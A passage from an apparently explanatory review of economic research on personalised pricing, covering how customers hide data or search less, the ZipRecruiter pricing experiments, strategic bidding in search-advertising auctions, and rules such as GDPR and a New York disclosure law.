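An earlier experiment by Brokesova and colleagues (2014), in which computers played the buyers, had similar results. According to Heiny and colleagues, its sellers changed their prices in the predicted directions but not to the predicted levels. In both experiments, sellers tended to lower their prices in the second period even when they had no strategic reason to.

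Neither this experiment nor the one by Bó and colleagues varied the cost of hiding. Research on privacy outside these pricing games doesn't settle how much people would pay to hide either. Heiny and colleagues cite two studies in which people gave up personal data for very little, regardless of what they said about privacy, and another in which shoppers took account of websites' certified privacy protection. Those studies concern privacy for its own sake, but a customer who doesn't care about privacy may still hide to get a discount.

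### Searching less to reveal less

Customers can also reveal what they want while searching for it. On a platform with good search tools, a shopper who enters exact requirements finds a better match, but the platform can watch the search and raise the price immediately. In *Strategic Inattention in Product Search*, Hillenbrand and Hippel (2017) use "strategic inattention" to mean deliberately searching less to avoid this price increase.

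Hillenbrand and Hippel built a laboratory market in which using the search tool always led to better-fitting products, but they found that only sellers profited when buyers used it. This suggests that higher prices took away whatever buyers gained from a better match. Buyers who searched less to avoid those prices had to accept a worse match. Bó and colleagues count this loss as a separate harm caused by better data about customers.

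In the published version of the study, Hillenbrand and Hippel (2025) question how much online platforms benefit consumers and whether current regulation is effective.

### A field experiment with personal prices

The most detailed field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee for access to the résumés of suitable job seekers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) reports two randomised experiments that Dubé and Misra ran there in 2015 with newly registered small employers.

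In the first, 7,867 employers each saw one of ten monthly prices, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 reduced the number who subscribed by only a quarter, so the company had been charging far too little to maximise its profit. The researchers used these responses and the employers' answers to registration questions to estimate how demand varied with features such as an employer's state, the type of job and the benefits on offer.

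They estimated that the best single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55 percent compared with $99. Personal prices, which ranged from $126 to $6,292 with a median of $277, would raise profit by a further 19 percent.

The second experiment tested the approach on new employers, with personal prices capped at $499.

| Monthly price | Employers who subscribed | Revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|
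| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personal, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personal prices earned 10 percent more than a flat $249 in this test. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069), though revenue was close to the researchers' prediction. The increase over $99 was much larger and much more certain, but most of it came from raising the price for everyone.

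Dubé and Misra estimate that uncapped personal prices would reduce employers' average surplus by 25 percent compared with the best single price, from about $95 to $71. The company would gain less than $8 per employer, so total welfare would also fall. With the $499 cap, employers' surplus would fall by only 2 percent.

But more than 60 percent of employers would pay less than $327, and these tended to be smaller firms. Dubé and Misra therefore argue that personal prices could be better for customers overall if society gives enough weight to equality among them.

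That finding depends on the comparison with $327, a price the company never adopted. It later charged everyone $249, which is below the median personal price, so most employers would have paid more under personal pricing. None would have paid less than the original $99. In their earlier working paper, Dubé and Misra estimated that personal pricing would reduce total surplus by 47 percent compared with charging everyone $99.

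The study also suggests that withholding data doesn't always protect customers. The researchers divided the registration data into six groups and calculated what would happen if the company could use only some of them. Every combination left employers as a group worse off than the best single price would, but using more data sometimes did less harm. For example, if the company could set prices using only the benefits an employer offered, employers' average surplus would be almost $1 lower than if it could also use the employer's company type and number of vacancies.

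**Could employers respond strategically?** They had little opportunity to. They were new customers, so the company had no purchases from which to set their prices, and holding back had no obvious use. They could have given false answers when registering, but Dubé and Misra give three reasons to think that few did:

- The company didn't publish its prices, so most employers wouldn't have known that the price varied.
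- It used the same answers to find suitable candidates, so a false answer would have led to worse matches.
- The pricing formula used 133 variables, too many for an employer to work out which answers would lower the price.

The researchers couldn't check the answers. Their first reason also depends on secrecy, and Bó and colleagues found that people falsify their answers once they know how the answers will be used. Dubé and Misra accept that customers might respond differently in the long run. Their profit figures are therefore best read as what a seller can earn from customers who don't yet know that their data affect the price.

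### Advertisers that underbid

Advertisers have more reason than most shoppers to act strategically, because they buy constantly and can use software to do it. Amin and colleagues support their assumption that buyers are strategic by citing *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007). This study examined bids made between June 2002 and June 2003 in 1,000 of the busiest markets at Overture, which sold advertising links in search results.

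Overture's advertisers paid what they bid for each click. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids 61 cents. The first then gives up the top position and drops to 5 cents, the second drops to 6 cents, and the climb starts again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords, most of the time. Some advertisers used software to adjust their bids this way automatically.

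The pattern can reduce the seller's revenue. If there is only one position to sell, the average price in the example is 32.5 cents. If the winner instead paid the second-highest bid, both advertisers would do best to bid their true values, and the price would be 60 cents.

The researchers compared Overture's revenue from selling several positions with what it would have earned from an auction designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. For keywords with at least ten bidders on average, the alternative would have earned at least 7 percent more. Across all keywords, the alternative's estimated revenue for the average keyword was a third lower than Overture's actual revenue. These estimates are lower bounds, because the researchers took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, and the true value may have been higher.

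Strategic bidding continued after the search engines changed their auctions. For 12 days in 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes. Half of all spells at the top lasted no more than 14 minutes, far too short for changes in the value of a click to explain. In some markets the top advertisement changed much less often, and one advertiser stayed at the top for "car rent" on Yahoo! for almost the whole period. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* also found signs of cyclical bidding in detailed records from two leading search engines.

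Bidding below one's value is the closest behavior in this field evidence to refusing a price below one's value. But these advertisers were responding to each other's bids, and they adjusted within minutes. The bidding records show that buyers will underbid when they benefit immediately. That makes it plausible, but doesn't demonstrate, that they would also give up purchases to mislead a pricing algorithm.

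### What sellers do in practice, and the rules

There is good evidence that sellers use personal data to set prices. ZipRecruiter did so in its experiment. Bó and colleagues cite reports from Germany and the European Union that airlines charged people more if they used Macs or mobile phones. They also cite a finding by the Dutch consumer authority that the shopping platform Wish set prices by location.

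In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission described the tools that pricing companies offer retailers for what the agency calls surveillance pricing. These tools can use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. The staff used hypothetical examples, so they showed what sellers can do more clearly than how often they do it.

There is less proof that purchase history changes the price. The best-known case is a test that Amazon ran in 2000. According to Heiny and colleagues, Amazon charged different DVD prices to new customers, regular customers and people who had already bought the same disc. The test caused an outcry, and Amazon later committed to a policy against such pricing.

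Researchers have also used household purchase records to estimate what a seller could earn from history-based prices. Dubé and Misra report that these studies predict large increases in profit, but that most use simulations rather than tests with real customers. One study estimated that using demographic data alone would have raised Netflix's profit by only 0.8 percent. Purchase history may well be more valuable, but simulations based on past behaviour leave out how customers would change their behaviour once they knew it affected prices.

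It is uncertain how many customers know about personalised pricing. In a 2018 European Commission survey cited by Bó and colleagues, 44 percent of consumers said they knew about it and understood how it worked, and a similar share believed that it brought them discounts. Probably far fewer take it into account when they shop. A seller could therefore profit from using purchase history now but lose from it later, as more customers learn to respond.

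Current rules mostly require sellers to inform customers or ask for their consent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires companies to explain clearly how they use personal data. Dubé and Misra note that it may also require companies to get consent before showing a personalised price, and that California's 2018 privacy law has similar provisions. The Dutch authority ordered Wish to be open about its pricing algorithm.

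A New York law that took effect in November 2025 goes further by requiring businesses to put a notice beside any price that an algorithm set using the customer's personal data. The notice doesn't have to say which data the algorithm used, so the customer still can't tell whether an earlier purchase raised the price, or whether hiding that purchase would have lowered it.
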